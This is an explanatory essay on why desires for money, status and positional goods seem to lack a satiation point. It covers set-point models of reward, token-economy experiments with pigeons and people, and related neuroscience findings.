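# Money, Status and Positional Goods: Why Some Human Wants Seem to Have No Satiation Point

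## What satiation means for food, money and rank

Satiation is the point at which a person has had enough of something and stops seeking more. People reach it several times a day with food and water, but many seem never to reach it with money, rank or the goods that mark rank.

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) contrasted the desire for food with the desire for houses, clothes, carriages and furniture while explaining the rent of land. A rich man, he observed, eats about as much as his poor neighbour. His food may be better and take more labour to prepare, but his desire for it is limited by what his stomach can hold. A palace and a great wardrobe, however, differ from a hovel and a few rags almost as much in quantity as in quality. Smith wrote that the desire for things of this kind "seems to have no limit or certain boundary". Because the desire for food is limited, he thought,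 people who have more than they can eat exchange the surplus for ornaments, which the poor make in order to eat.

In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that all mankind has a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, divided needs into absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but feel relative needs only if satisfying those needs lifts them above other people. Keynes thought that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level.

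All three were clever observers, but none of them measured anything. Smith's comparison is also a little uneven, because it sets a bodily limit on quantity against an open list of different things. The rich man in his account wants chairs, then a carriage, then another house, rather than an endless number of chairs. Even with food, a person with a full stomach may still want better food. *Adam Smith and the Human Stomach* (Davis, 1954) treats the capacity of the stomach and the satiation of wants for food as separate topics, and has another section on the differing costs of diets.

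### Reinforcers, set points and status

A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Skinner (1953) argued in *Science and Human Behavior* that the only way to identify one is to make the event depend on some response and see whether the response becomes more common. Food and water are primary reinforcers, which strengthen behaviour without prior learning. A thirsty toddler who gets a drink by pointing at the tap will point at it again. A conditioned reinforcer strengthens behaviour because it has been paired with another reinforcer. If a hungry pigeon gets food every time a light comes on, the light alone will eventually strengthen the behaviour it follows. The chime of an ice-cream van probably works on children in much the same way.

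A generalized reinforcer is a conditioned reinforcer linked to two or more other reinforcers, and money is the standard example. Money motivates people at most moments because it works when they are hungry, cold or bored, while food works only when they are hungry. Skinner also classed attention, approval, affection and the submission of others as generalized reinforcers, and he held that prestige is reinforcing only to the extent that it guarantees that other people will act in certain ways.

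The terms for bodily needs come from physiology. A set point is the target level of an internal quantity, such as body temperature, and being above or below it is worse than being at it. Drive is the distance between the current internal state and the set point. A warm room reduces drive in a walker chilled by snow but increases it in an overheated runner. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a reduction in drive and punishment as an increase, so the value of a warm room depends entirely on the state of the person entering it.

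*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. People give status to someone who seems able to help them reach their own goals, such as the colleague whom everyone asks for advice before a big speech. A supervisor who got his job through nepotism, and whose staff obey him without respecting him, has power but little status. Wealth is also distinct from status. Income can bring a person status only if it is higher than the income of the people around her, and in some groups it has no effect, as in a university research group cited in the review, where status came mainly from technical skill.

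A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have, such as the largest house in the street. Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, argued that no amount of economic growth can satiate desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* explains that this is because higher productivity does not let everyone be president of the company. The entry also includes pleasant tourist spots among its examples. Crowds spoil those whether or not any visitor cares about outdoing the others, so the entry uses the term more broadly than the definition above.

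### Wanting, wellbeing and choice

Saying that a woman "has enough money" can mean that she stops working for more, that more no longer improves how her life feels, or that she would decline more even if it were free. These can be called satiation of wanting, of wellbeing and of choice. Testing for satiation of wanting means looking at how she spends her time, testing for satiation of wellbeing means asking her how her life is going, and testing for satiation of choice means offering her the money.

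A surgeon of fifty-five might keep a full list of private patients even though her life feels no better than it did on half the income. Her wellbeing has satiated with respect to money, but she still wants more. Hobbes argued that such people do not always hope for a more intense delight than they already have, and might be content with moderate power, but cannot make sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. Skinner separated what strengthens behaviour from what people report as pleasant. The two can conflict, since people sometimes call an event unpleasant although it demonstrably reinforces what they do. He mentions the miser who will starve before he gives up his money. An observer could not tell from the surgeon's appointment book alone whether she is being prudent, as Hobbes would suggest, or showing the effects of her history, as Skinner would.

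Now suppose that the surgeon retires, and a year later is pleased to receive an unexpected legacy. Her wanting has satiated, but her choice has not. Keynes meant this condition when he called absolute needs satisfied, since he expected that people would "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". Satiation of this kind depends on the pay on offer, and the surgeon may come back for a week at five times her old fee. A forum post, *Viewing animals as economic agents*, makes the same distinction for animals. An animal may stop pursuing something because it is sated, meaning that it would prefer no more even if more were freely available, or because something else has become a better use of its time, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases.

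Someone who would turn a thing down for free will not normally work for it, so satiation of choice usually brings satiation of wanting. The exception is a person who likes the work itself, such as a founder who gives away every dividend but keeps working. Someone who will not work for a thing may still accept it for free, as the legacy example shows.

Someone who refuses money may still want more of it, but not the obligation that comes with it. Hobbes remarked that a benefit from an equal, if it is too large to repay, puts the recipient in the position of a desperate debtor and breeds secret hatred. A man might send back a cheque from his brother-in-law but happily accept the same sum as a tax refund. A fair test of choice would therefore have to offer money without obligation.

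Satiation of wellbeing does not follow from either of the other two kinds. A dieter refuses a pudding she would enjoy. A plumber turns down weekend jobs because losing his weekends would harm his life more than the extra money would improve it. Surveys of income and happiness are therefore evidence about wellbeing, while records of when people retire are evidence about wanting at the going wage, and neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

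### Satiation and diminishing returns

Diminishing returns means that each further unit adds less value than the last. The added value can keep shrinking forever without reaching zero, so diminishing returns is not the same as satiation, though people often confuse the two. The table compares three ways the value of a good might depend on x, the amount a person has.

| Shape of the curve | Example | Value of a little more | What the person does if more is free |
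| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peaks and falls | 20x − x² | 20 − 2x: positive up to x = 10, negative beyond it | Takes it up to 10, then refuses |
| Levels off | 10x up to x = 10, then 100 | 10 up to x = 10, then zero | Takes it up to 10, then does not care |
| Logarithm | ln x | 1/x: shrinks, never reaches zero | Always takes it |

Drinking water has a curve of the first shape. Too little is quickly fatal to most land animals, and too much is also harmful and can kill, as *Viewing animals as economic agents* points out. Set-point models build this in. In the version that *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies to salt, an animal already at its set point gets a negative reward from taking in more. A monthly data allowance on a phone is closer to the curve that levels off, since gigabytes beyond what the owner can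 use are worth nothing to her and do her no harm. For money, economists often use the logarithm. The forum post has the same asymmetry in mind when it observes that a rich person may barely care about a further sum but will rarely feel worse off for getting it. (The post says the same of dopamine, and a commenter objected that dopamine signals errors in the prediction of reward and is not something that animals want. The point about money does not depend on this.)

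A logarithmic curve never stops rising, but it can look as if it does. If the value of an income is its natural logarithm, doubling the income adds 0.69, whether from £5,000 to £10,000 a year or from £500,000 to £1 million. On a graph with pounds along the bottom, the second step takes up about half the width but supplies only 13 per cent of the total rise from £5,000 to £1 million, so it looks nearly flat. To establish satiation, researchers have to show that the slope reaches zero, not just that it becomes small.

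In an intermediate case, a want has an upper bound but no satiation point. On the curve 100x/(x + 10), for example, every additional unit of x adds something, but the total never reaches 100. In practice, the gains would soon be too small to notice, and a person might well not make even a small effort to get them.

### A full stomach and a full bank account

Satiation with food happens within a session. Even when food is always available, people and animals stop eating when they are full and start again once their bodies have used up what they ate. Wealth is a stock, so satiation with it would mean reaching a level of savings at which a person no longer seeks more. A worker who goes home at six has usually had enough of working for the day, but this doesn't show that he has all the savings he wants.

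A limit on how much people can consume at once does not tightly limit how much they want to have in reserve. Nobody can eat a thousand dinners tonight, but a person can sensibly want enough money to buy that many. Even so, three meals a day for forty years comes to a finite 43,800 meals. Uncertainty about the future, or concern for people who will live in it, removes the limit. Hobbes thought that a person wants to secure "the way of his future desire" as well as to enjoy things once. Keynes was less sympathetic to this habit of looking ahead. He retold a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect a debt of two thousand pounds, hears that it will double if he waits another year, and leaves unpaid, as he evidently does every year.

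Money also differs from food in that it cannot have a set point in the strict sense, which requires value to fall once the amount passes that point. If the owner of a good can store or discard any surplus at no cost, having eleven units cannot be worse for her than having ten, because she can always turn eleven into ten. Her value curve may flatten, but it cannot fall. The same applies to bottled water kept in a cellar, even though the body has a set point for water.

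Such a good can still have a ceiling. If the owner has uses for only ten units, an eleventh adds nothing, and she will make no effort to get it. A savings target is not a set point. A couple who need £40,000 for a house deposit may stop saving when they have it, but having £41,000 would not be worse.

The assumption of free disposal is only roughly true of money. A large fortune attracts thieves and relatives who want help, its owner needs accountants, and giving it away well takes effort. These problems could make a very rich person worse off than a fairly rich one. They take away from the owner's safety and time, though, and someone who minds them can usually reduce them by parting with some of the money.

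By the same argument, food loses its set point once its owner can sell it. Smith's rich man cannot eat more than his neighbour because his stomach limits him, but he is glad to own more grain than he can eat because he can exchange the surplus for furniture.

Rank fits this scheme less well than money does. A person cannot store spare status, because it consists of what other people think of her and how they treat her. Status may also be a burden. In Anderson and colleagues' account, people defer to someone in the hope of getting help, so more deference may well bring more requests, and some people's desire for status might peak and then fall. If the need is relative in Keynes's sense, a person can also lose a satisfying position without losing anything she owns, because others have moved up. Whoever holds the top place in a group has no higher rank available there, but she may go on wanting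 more.

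## Set-point models of reward and the problem money poses for them

Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory was the leading theory of motivation in psychology in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull held that a need arises when the body departs from its best state, that the need produces a drive, and that an outcome rewards an animal by reducing the drive. Food rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. The theory therefore predicts satiation, because food can't reward a rat that has no hunger left to reduce.

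Keramati and Gutkin name three things that Hull's theory could not explain. Animals prepare for needs they do not yet have. They work for secondary reinforcers such as money, which do nothing for the body by themselves. Food delivered straight into a vein nourishes them but does not reward them. Keramati and Gutkin's model keeps Hull's idea of reward and combines it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent uses the rewards it receives to learn which actions bring the most reward over time.

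### Reward as a fall in drive

The model describes the state of the body as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level and temperature. Each has a set point h*, and the formula for drive is

D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the state by k, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

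For a single quantity, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes drive the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and each portion of food raises the level by 2.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same portion is five times as rewarding at 4 as at 8, and at 10 it is a punishment. The reward also depends on the size of the portion. An animal at 4 gets a reward of 36 from a portion of 6 but none from a portion of 12, which leaves it as far above the set point as it was below. Keramati and Gutkin propose this as a test of the model, because rival models that multiply portion size by hunger predict that a bigger portion is always better.

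Their main result concerns animals that discount the future. Such an animal multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a number between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. For any path that ends at the set point,

discounted rewards = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted drives

The starting drive is fixed, so the behaviour that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes discounted drive. With γ = 0.9, an animal at 4 that eats three portions straight away collects 20 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.81 × 4 = 34.04. If it waits one step before starting, it collects only 30.64 and spends longer hungry. Without discounting, both paths give 36 and the animal has no reason to hurry. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep their bodies stable.

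An animal that learns in this way can also act before it needs to. In one experiment, researchers presented a distinctive cue before giving animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In the model's account of this experiment, the set point stays the same throughout. By the same reasoning, a person who saves more each year may be preparing for a shortage, so her savings alone do not show that her target has risen.

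### Saccharin and food in the stomach

Drive-reduction theory lost favour partly because animals seemed to work for things that met no need. Juechems and Summerfield give two examples in *Where does value come from?* (2019). Hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and animals go on eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal estimates the reward from taste, before it has digested anything. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes as if it will reduce hunger. Food delivered into a vein changes the state of the body but has no taste, so it is not rewarding. They support this with an experiment by McFarland (1969), who trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water and then moved the water to a yellow key. Animals that got the water by mouth switched to the yellow key, but those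 that got it through a tube into the stomach did not. Taste therefore made the water rewarding, but it did not determine when the animals stopped. When McFarland varied how much of the water came by each route, they stopped after the same total amount.

This reply works better for saccharin than for continued eating. Food in the stomach still moves the model animal towards its set point, so it should eat less afterwards, and if it is already full it should not eat at all. An animal that eats past its set point must be getting some further reward. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus to the reward from each portion. In the example above, a bonus of 8 turns the −4 at level 10 into +4, but at level 12 the reward is −4 even with the bonus. The animal still stops eating, but as if its set point were 12.

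Another question is why animals do not learn that saccharin fails to feed them. Keramati and Gutkin allow that evolution, as well as learning, may have shaped what animals expect from a taste, and they note that their proof holds only if those expectations are right on average. Animals can learn from the later effects of what they drink. In a study by Grove and colleagues (2022), cited in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

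Juechems and Summerfield concede that set points explain only part of what people seek. They accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, whatever the set point, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert. This matters for money because someone might simply like getting richer.

### Learned set points for money and status

Keramati and Gutkin's model applies only to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and they described social rewards as a key challenge. In their model, money is only a conditioned reinforcer. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn new set points, so that financial stability, moral worth and professional status each have a current level and a desired level, just as hunger does. A school student who decides to become a lawyer finds studying rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. She does not have to work out the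 total reward from every possible career. Levels can also drift if a person does nothing. An unpaid credit card debt, for example, grows much as thirst does.

They admit that "it seems incongruous to propose a 'setpoint' for wealth", because getting richer does not always reduce the desire to get richer still. They reply that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, and that people mentally divide their money into separate pots. People often spend an unexpected surplus in one pot freely instead of moving it to one that is short.

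Neither observation gives much support to a set point for wealth. The driver's target covers only one shift. Each pot may well have a target, but the proposal doesn't limit how many pots a person can open. A couple with a full holiday fund might start saving for a boat.

The proposal also leaves open where the targets come from. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent chooses goals for the reward they bring. Juechems and Summerfield point out that this explanation is circular if reward is itself progress towards a goal. They suggest that simple needs lead to simple goals, which then require more complex ones, and that friends and advertisers supply others. They say they do not know how people compute their goals, and think the process is probably partly arbitrary.

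### Holdings and targets in the brain

If set points govern how people seek money, the brain must track how much money a person has and how far she is from her target. Several experiments have looked for signs of this tracking with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity.

In an earlier gambling experiment by Juechems, people accepted or rejected a series of bets in separate episodes. Their past winnings had no bearing on which bet was best, and the display never showed the total. Even so, activity in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes tracked how much they had accumulated in the episode, and they became more cautious as that amount grew. Juechems and Summerfield also describe an experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues (2014) in which each option a person chose kept paying or charging them for the rest of a short block.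 Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is in the same part of the brain, tracked the cumulative expected value of the options they held. *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory* (Yang, Li and Stuphorn, 2022) reports that, in macaques gambling for tokens, some individual neurons in the anterior insula encoded how many tokens the animal currently had.

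Other experiments gave people a target. Symmonds, Bossaerts and Dolan (2010), in *A Behavioral and Neural Evaluation of Prospective Decision-Making under Risk*, scanned sixteen people as they made blocks of five choices between a certain £2 and a lottery worth £2 on average. A block could earn them money only if its total reached a target, which was £7 or £12 in the scanner. Five safe choices add up to £10, so people had to gamble to reach the higher target. According to Juechems and Summerfield, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region further back and higher up, reflected the target.

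Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, studied how the pressure of a target changes over time. In each block, eighteen people had eight choices to collect a required number of points, and lost all the block's points if they fell short. The researchers measured the pressure by dividing the points still needed by the choices remaining. Someone 240 points short needs 60 per choice with four choices left, but 120 with two left. People took more risks as this figure rose, even after the researchers allowed for how good the risky options were.

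The figure also predicted activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which rose with the pressure when people chose the safer option and fell with it when they chose the riskier one. Activity that simply tracked distance from a target would not change direction like this. Kolling and colleagues suggest that evidence for a risky choice may build up in this region until there is enough to make it, but they say this needs more experiments. Activity in another region, the lateral frontal pole, tracked the pressure in the same direction whichever option people chose.

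To test the idea that people balance several needs, Juechems and colleagues (2019) had participants stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance. Juechems and Summerfield call this preliminary evidence, partly because both animals ultimately earned money. The rules also made balance profitable, so people who cared only about money would have balanced the animals too.

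These experiments make it fairly plausible that the brain can keep track of money in the way a set point would require. But where there was a target, the experimenters had chosen it and paid people to reach it. None tested whether people have their own level of wealth at which they would stop seeking more.

### A target that recedes

The model can produce endless accumulation if the target rises with a person's holdings. Suppose a woman's target is always 1.5 times what she has. With £10,000 she wants £15,000. Once she has £15,000 she wants £22,500, and then £33,750. If her holdings are h, the gap between her target and her holdings is 1.5h − h = 0.5h, which grows as she gets richer and is zero only when she has nothing.

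She can still reach some targets that rise as she saves. If her target is £6,000 plus half of what she has, she reaches it at £12,000. If it is £6,000 plus 90 per cent of what she has, she reaches it at £60,000. In general, she reaches a target of a + bh when her holdings, h, equal a/(1 − b), as long as b is less than 1. A target of this kind stays out of reach forever only if it rises by at least a pound for every pound she saves. It would be hard to tell a b of 0.95 from a b of 1 by watching someone for a few years.

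The timing of the target's move raises a further difficulty. Suppose again that drive is the squared distance from the target, with money in thousands of pounds, and that the target moves at the same moment as her holdings. When she goes from 10 to 12, the target goes from 15 to 18, so the gap grows from 5 to 6 and drive rises from 25 to 36. Her reward is −11, and she would do best to give her money away. To keep her earning, the model has to calculate the reward against the old target of 15. The gap then falls from 5 to 3 and drive falls from 25 to 9, which gives her a reward of 16. The target moves to 18 only afterwards, raising drive to 36, and she must not count this rise against earning, or she would learn that earning makes her worse off. The model therefore needs some shortsightedness as well as a moving target. Keramati and Gutkin's proof no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed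 set point, so she can collect reward after reward while her drive goes up.

The constant bonus that Keramati and Gutkin use for tasty food offers a simpler explanation of why the desire for money doesn't satiate. With food, the penalty for overshooting the set point grows until it outweighs the bonus. Surplus money brings almost no such penalty, so someone with even a slight liking for getting more would never stop earning if it took no time or effort. This explains the difference between food and money without a moving set point, but it assumes the liking without explaining it.

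A model with a movable target risks explaining any behaviour. If a man stops pursuing money at £50,000, one can say that this was his target, and if he carries on, that his target must have been higher. Juechems and Summerfield's version is even more flexible, because one of its parameters can be set so that a single goal dominates all the others, as they suggest a drug does in addiction.

The model makes predictions only if researchers determine the target independently, by setting it themselves or asking people in advance, and commit to a rule for how it moves. If the rule sets the target at 1.5 times holdings, a woman who inherits £20,000 should raise her target by £30,000, and lower it by the same amount if she loses the money. She should also work harder or take more risks when her target rises, even if her holdings and pay stay the same. Kolling and colleagues' results suggest that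 people respond to a target in roughly this way over eight choices, but they don't show how people's own targets move over years.

Researchers have taken moving set points further in the study of addiction. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe a model of cocaine use in which the set point shifts and the user takes more and more of the drug over time. They also point out that an agent with a fixed set point can appear to have a moving one because it has learned to prepare for future needs. The review deals mainly with hunger, thirst, salt and temperature, for which there is good evidence that signals about the body's state reach the brain's dopamine system. They still present set points for money as a proposal, citing Juechems and Summerfield. The most relevant social evidence they cite is a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) of a circuit in the hypothalamus that helps keep an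 animal's social contact in balance. They cite no comparable circuit for wealth or rank.

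## Why a token that buys many things keeps its value

Skinner concluded that because money serves many needs, its power hardly depends on which of them a person feels at the moment. This explanation of money's appeal does not need a set point for wealth. In *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) explain that serving many needs should make a generalized reinforcer such as money stronger and more durable than a reinforcer that serves only one.

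Teachers and therapists rely on this idea when they run a token economy, in which people earn tokens and later exchange them for things they want. Athabasca University's *Token Economies* gives the example of a child who has just come home from a film. She may not bother to earn tokens that evening if they buy only television, but she may still want them if they also buy a later bedtime, a special snack or a chance to help her dad fix the car.

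### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose each need is active 30 per cent of the time, and needs come and go independently. A token that serves one need is then useful 30 per cent of the time. A token that serves n needs is useless only when all of them are inactive, which happens 0.7ⁿ of the time, so it is useful 1 − 0.7ⁿ of the time.

How much she wants the token depends on how strong her needs are. Suppose each active need is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10, and she spends the token on the strongest one. The last column of the table gives the average strength of the need the token meets, counting zero when no need is active.

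| Needs the token serves | Share of the time she wants it | Average strength of the need it meets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 51% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 83% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 97% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 8.4 |

Increasing the number of needs a token can meet from one to ten takes it from usually useless to almost always useful, and another ten add little.

The result depends heavily on the needs being independent. A voucher for ten kinds of sandwich does not serve ten independent needs, because one large lunch weakens the appeal of all of them. The needs that money serves can also subside together, as they might on an all-inclusive holiday. Suppose someone else provides everything on one day in five, and each need is active 37.5 per cent of the time on the other days, which keeps the overall figure at 30 per cent. A token for ten needs is then useful 79 per cent of the time, and adding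 more needs cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

A token that keeps its value while stored can also meet needs that have not yet arisen. If a need has a 30 per cent chance of being active on any given day, it has a 92 per cent chance of being active at least once in a week. Even a voucher for one thing is therefore usually worth having if it doesn't expire. Money serves many needs and also keeps its value fairly well, so a guest on the all-inclusive holiday will still pick up a £20 note.

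### How many tokens are enough

The table shows how often a person with no tokens wants one, but not how many she wants. Suppose she has ten such needs, and each uses up one token on every day it is active. Over thirty days she will use 90 tokens on average. The first token is almost certain to be used, the 91st has slightly less than an even chance, and the 111th has less than a 1 per cent chance. She can't use a 301st, because ten needs can use at most 300 tokens in thirty days.

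On Skinner's account, then, tokens do satiate once a person has enough to meet every present and expected need they serve. Pooling explains why money is rarely useless in the way that a second dinner is, but not why someone with a hundred times what she will ever spend would want more.

A want without limit needs some further explanation. The list of needs might keep growing, the person might look ever further ahead, or money might serve one need that has no satiation point. If nine of her ten needs are easy to satisfy but the tenth is a desire to outrank the neighbours, she may go on wanting money for the tenth alone. The desire for money is only as satiable as the least satiable desire that money can serve, so in that case the desire for rank has to explain why she keeps wanting more.

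### Pigeons with three kinds of token

In 1936 Wolfe let three chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, exchangeable for water, and black ones, exchangeable for peanuts. After sixteen hours without food or without water, they generally chose the chip that matched what they lacked. This is how tokens for a single need should work. Wolfe did not include a chip that bought both, and DeFulio and colleagues report that none of the dozens of laboratory token studies since then had examined generalized reinforcement.

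Researchers tested this idea with six pigeons. The tokens were small lamps that lit up when a pigeon pecked a key. Green tokens bought food, red tokens bought water, and white tokens bought either. In one experiment, the pigeons were short of water but had free food in their home cages. When red and white tokens each took one peck to earn, four of the six pigeons tended to prefer white. The six birds earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for each red one, but the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10.04.

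Pooling does not obviously explain this preference. The pigeons had all the food they wanted at home and exchanged 92 per cent of their white tokens for water, so a white token should have been worth little more to them than a red one. They may simply have learned that white tokens brought a reward on both sides of the chamber. DeFulio and colleagues acknowledge that, because only one need was active at a time, their white tokens were closer to single-need tokens than to general ones.

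In a second experiment they raised the number of pecks needed to earn a token. Hungry pigeons stopped earning green and red tokens altogether once these took 25 pecks and white ones still took one. When white tokens were made harder to earn instead, it took up to 100 pecks per token to produce a similar fall in the number earned. This looks like good evidence that general tokens are stronger, though the experiment's layout may account for part of the difference. The two sides of the chamber operated in turn, and while the water side was on, a hungry pigeon could get food only by earning a white token, whereas a green token was never its only way to get food.

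A year later, Tan and Hackenberg, in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, tested six new pigeons over a much wider range of work requirements, from one peck per token up to 1,500. As the requirement rises, a pigeon at first pecks more in total to protect its supply, and then gives up. The requirement at which total pecking peaks therefore measures how much the pigeon values the token. After adjustment for how much each pigeon consumed at the lowest requirement, the average peak came at 331 for food tokens, 215 for white tokens and 99 for water tokens.

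This order does not fit well with Skinner's account. A pigeon can always spend a white token on food, so it should never be worth less than a food token. Tan and Hackenberg point out that the comparison was uneven. White tokens took one more peck to exchange, though this hardly matters when earning a token takes hundreds. More importantly, the pigeons were short of both food and water when they worked for white tokens, but short of only one when they worked for green or red.

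They also had the pigeons choose between two kinds of token, in sessions that supplied all their food and water. The pigeons preferred food tokens to white ones and white ones to water tokens. When the alternative was a water token, they spent most of their white tokens on food, and the adjusted peak price for white was 237. When the alternative was a food token, they spent most of their white tokens on water, and the adjusted peak price was 55. The value of a white token depended on what else was on offer. This supports the idea that a general token can stand in for whatever is missing, but not the stronger claim that being general makes it more valuable than any specific token.

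Tan and Hackenberg also used a progressive ratio schedule, on which each reward requires more pecks than the last until the pigeon stops working. The last requirement the pigeons completed averaged 280 pecks for food tokens, 214 for water tokens and 207 for white tokens. The differences were not statistically significant, and the order varied from bird to bird.

*Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons* (Andrade and Hackenberg, 2017) tests satiation most directly. Four pigeons first had to earn all their food and water in the sessions. At equal prices, three of them earned mostly white tokens, while the fourth earned mostly specific ones. The pigeons then got free access to food and water outside the sessions. If tokens matter only because of the needs they serve, the pigeons should have largely stopped working for them.

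The pigeons' work for tokens fell sharply but did not stop. Some pecking continued even when it no longer produced tokens, so a lasting attachment to the tokens can't be the whole reason. In that condition the pigeons could still get food and water by pecking, and they may have wanted a little during a session despite having plenty at home. Some conditioned reinforcers also keep working after the reward they are linked to has lost its value, which is a separate mechanism from pooling. The large fall is the clearer result, and it is what we would expect from Skinner's argument for an animal whose needs are met.

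None of these experiments tested the part of the argument about future needs. DeFulio and colleagues' pigeons could build up tokens within a session, but once they began an exchange they had to spend them all. No pigeon could save for the following week, and saving is a large part of what people do with money.

### Token experiments with people

Researchers can test pooling in people by giving them the things the tokens buy before a session. Tokens that serve only one need should then lose their effect, while tokens that serve many should keep most of it. Moher and colleagues (2008), whose design appears in slides from Penn State, used this approach in a classroom of adolescents with intellectual disabilities. They linked tokens to items the students could exchange them for, then either gave the students access to those items before the session or restricted it.

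Russell and colleagues (2018) used progressive ratio schedules to study a similar question. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, *Using progressive ratio schedules to evaluate tokens as generalized conditioned reinforcers*, tokens can remain effective even when the snack they buy has become less appealing. In one experiment of this kind, with two boys and a girl aged seven to eight who had developmental delays, two of the children worked hardest for tokens and the third for snacks. Free access before the session changed how hard they would work for snacks but not for tokens.

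Pooling predicts this pattern if the tokens also buy something other than snacks. But the study had only three children, and a token that had become attractive in itself would produce the same pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the child their fill of everything the tokens could buy, as Andrade and Hackenberg tried to do with their pigeons.

*Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* (Kim, Shawler and Gilroy, 2026) reviews 31 experiments with 307 participants on how hard people will work for rewards as the amount of work required rises. It found that researchers rarely compared rewards available only in the session with rewards also available elsewhere. That comparison matters most for satiation because, on Skinner's account, money would lose its appeal if people could get everything it buys for free.

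There is good evidence that tokens can reinforce behaviour. ABAI's *Token Reinforcement* (2023) describes how behaviour changes as expected when experimenters stop giving tokens, or give tokens they have never paired with anything. There is much less evidence that generalized tokens have special strength. In 2014, sixty-one years after Skinner's book, DeFulio and colleagues called the evidence for generalized reinforcement "surprisingly scant", and the later pigeon experiments support it only modestly. The argument is plausible mainly because the arithmetic is simple and money obviously buys many things.

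### Hunger and the desire for money

Pooling implies that hunger should have a fairly small effect on the desire for money. In the model with ten needs, if a person's hunger is at its full strength of 10, a token is worth 10 to her because she can spend it on food. If she has just eaten, the other nine needs still make the token worth 6.8 on average, whereas a food voucher would drop from 10 to nothing. The effect on money should be smaller still for someone who already has enough money for lunch, and hunger should make no difference if no food is for sale.

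A larger effect would need another mechanism, and one candidate is that hunger makes an animal respond more vigorously to signs of reward in general. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi, Berman and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of this in 24 rats. The rats learned that a sound meant one kind of food pellet was coming, and separately learned to press a lever for a different kind. When they were hungry, they pressed the lever more when the sound played, even though it had never signalled the food that the lever earned.

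An hour of free eating before the test abolished this effect, whether the rats had filled up on the pellets that the sound predicted or on a third kind that had not been used in training. Fullness therefore acted on food in general, which is why different foods do not count as separate needs. Variety still mattered, because in a later test the rats ate more of a food they had not just filled up on.

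In two further experiments, a sound that predicted a particular food still steered full rats towards the lever that earned that food, though less strongly than before. So being full removed the general push to work, but not the information about which lever earned which food. Holland had earlier found that the general push survived when experimenters made the food unappealing by pairing it with sickness. Lingawi and colleagues suggest that this method may reduce the value of food less than a full stomach does.

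These experiments used only food or sugary drinks as rewards, so they do not show that a hungry rat works harder for things it cannot eat. They therefore give little reason to expect hungry people to want money for its own sake.

### Habituation as a second cause of decline

A person may stop working for a reward because she has become used to it, not because she has had enough. This weakening of the response to something that happens repeatedly is called habituation, and Lloyd, Medina and colleagues argue in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (2014) that it affects all reinforcers. For example, animals will work to turn on a light, but they work less and less as a session goes on. Fullness cannot be the reason, because they have not consumed anything.

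An animal working for food may slow down because it is full, because it has habituated to the food, or both. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the food slightly or introducing an unrelated event, such as a new sound. Neither change empties the stomach, so if the animal starts working again, habituation probably caused at least part of the decline. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study in which people ate more while watching television, and they attribute this to the same kind of interruption.

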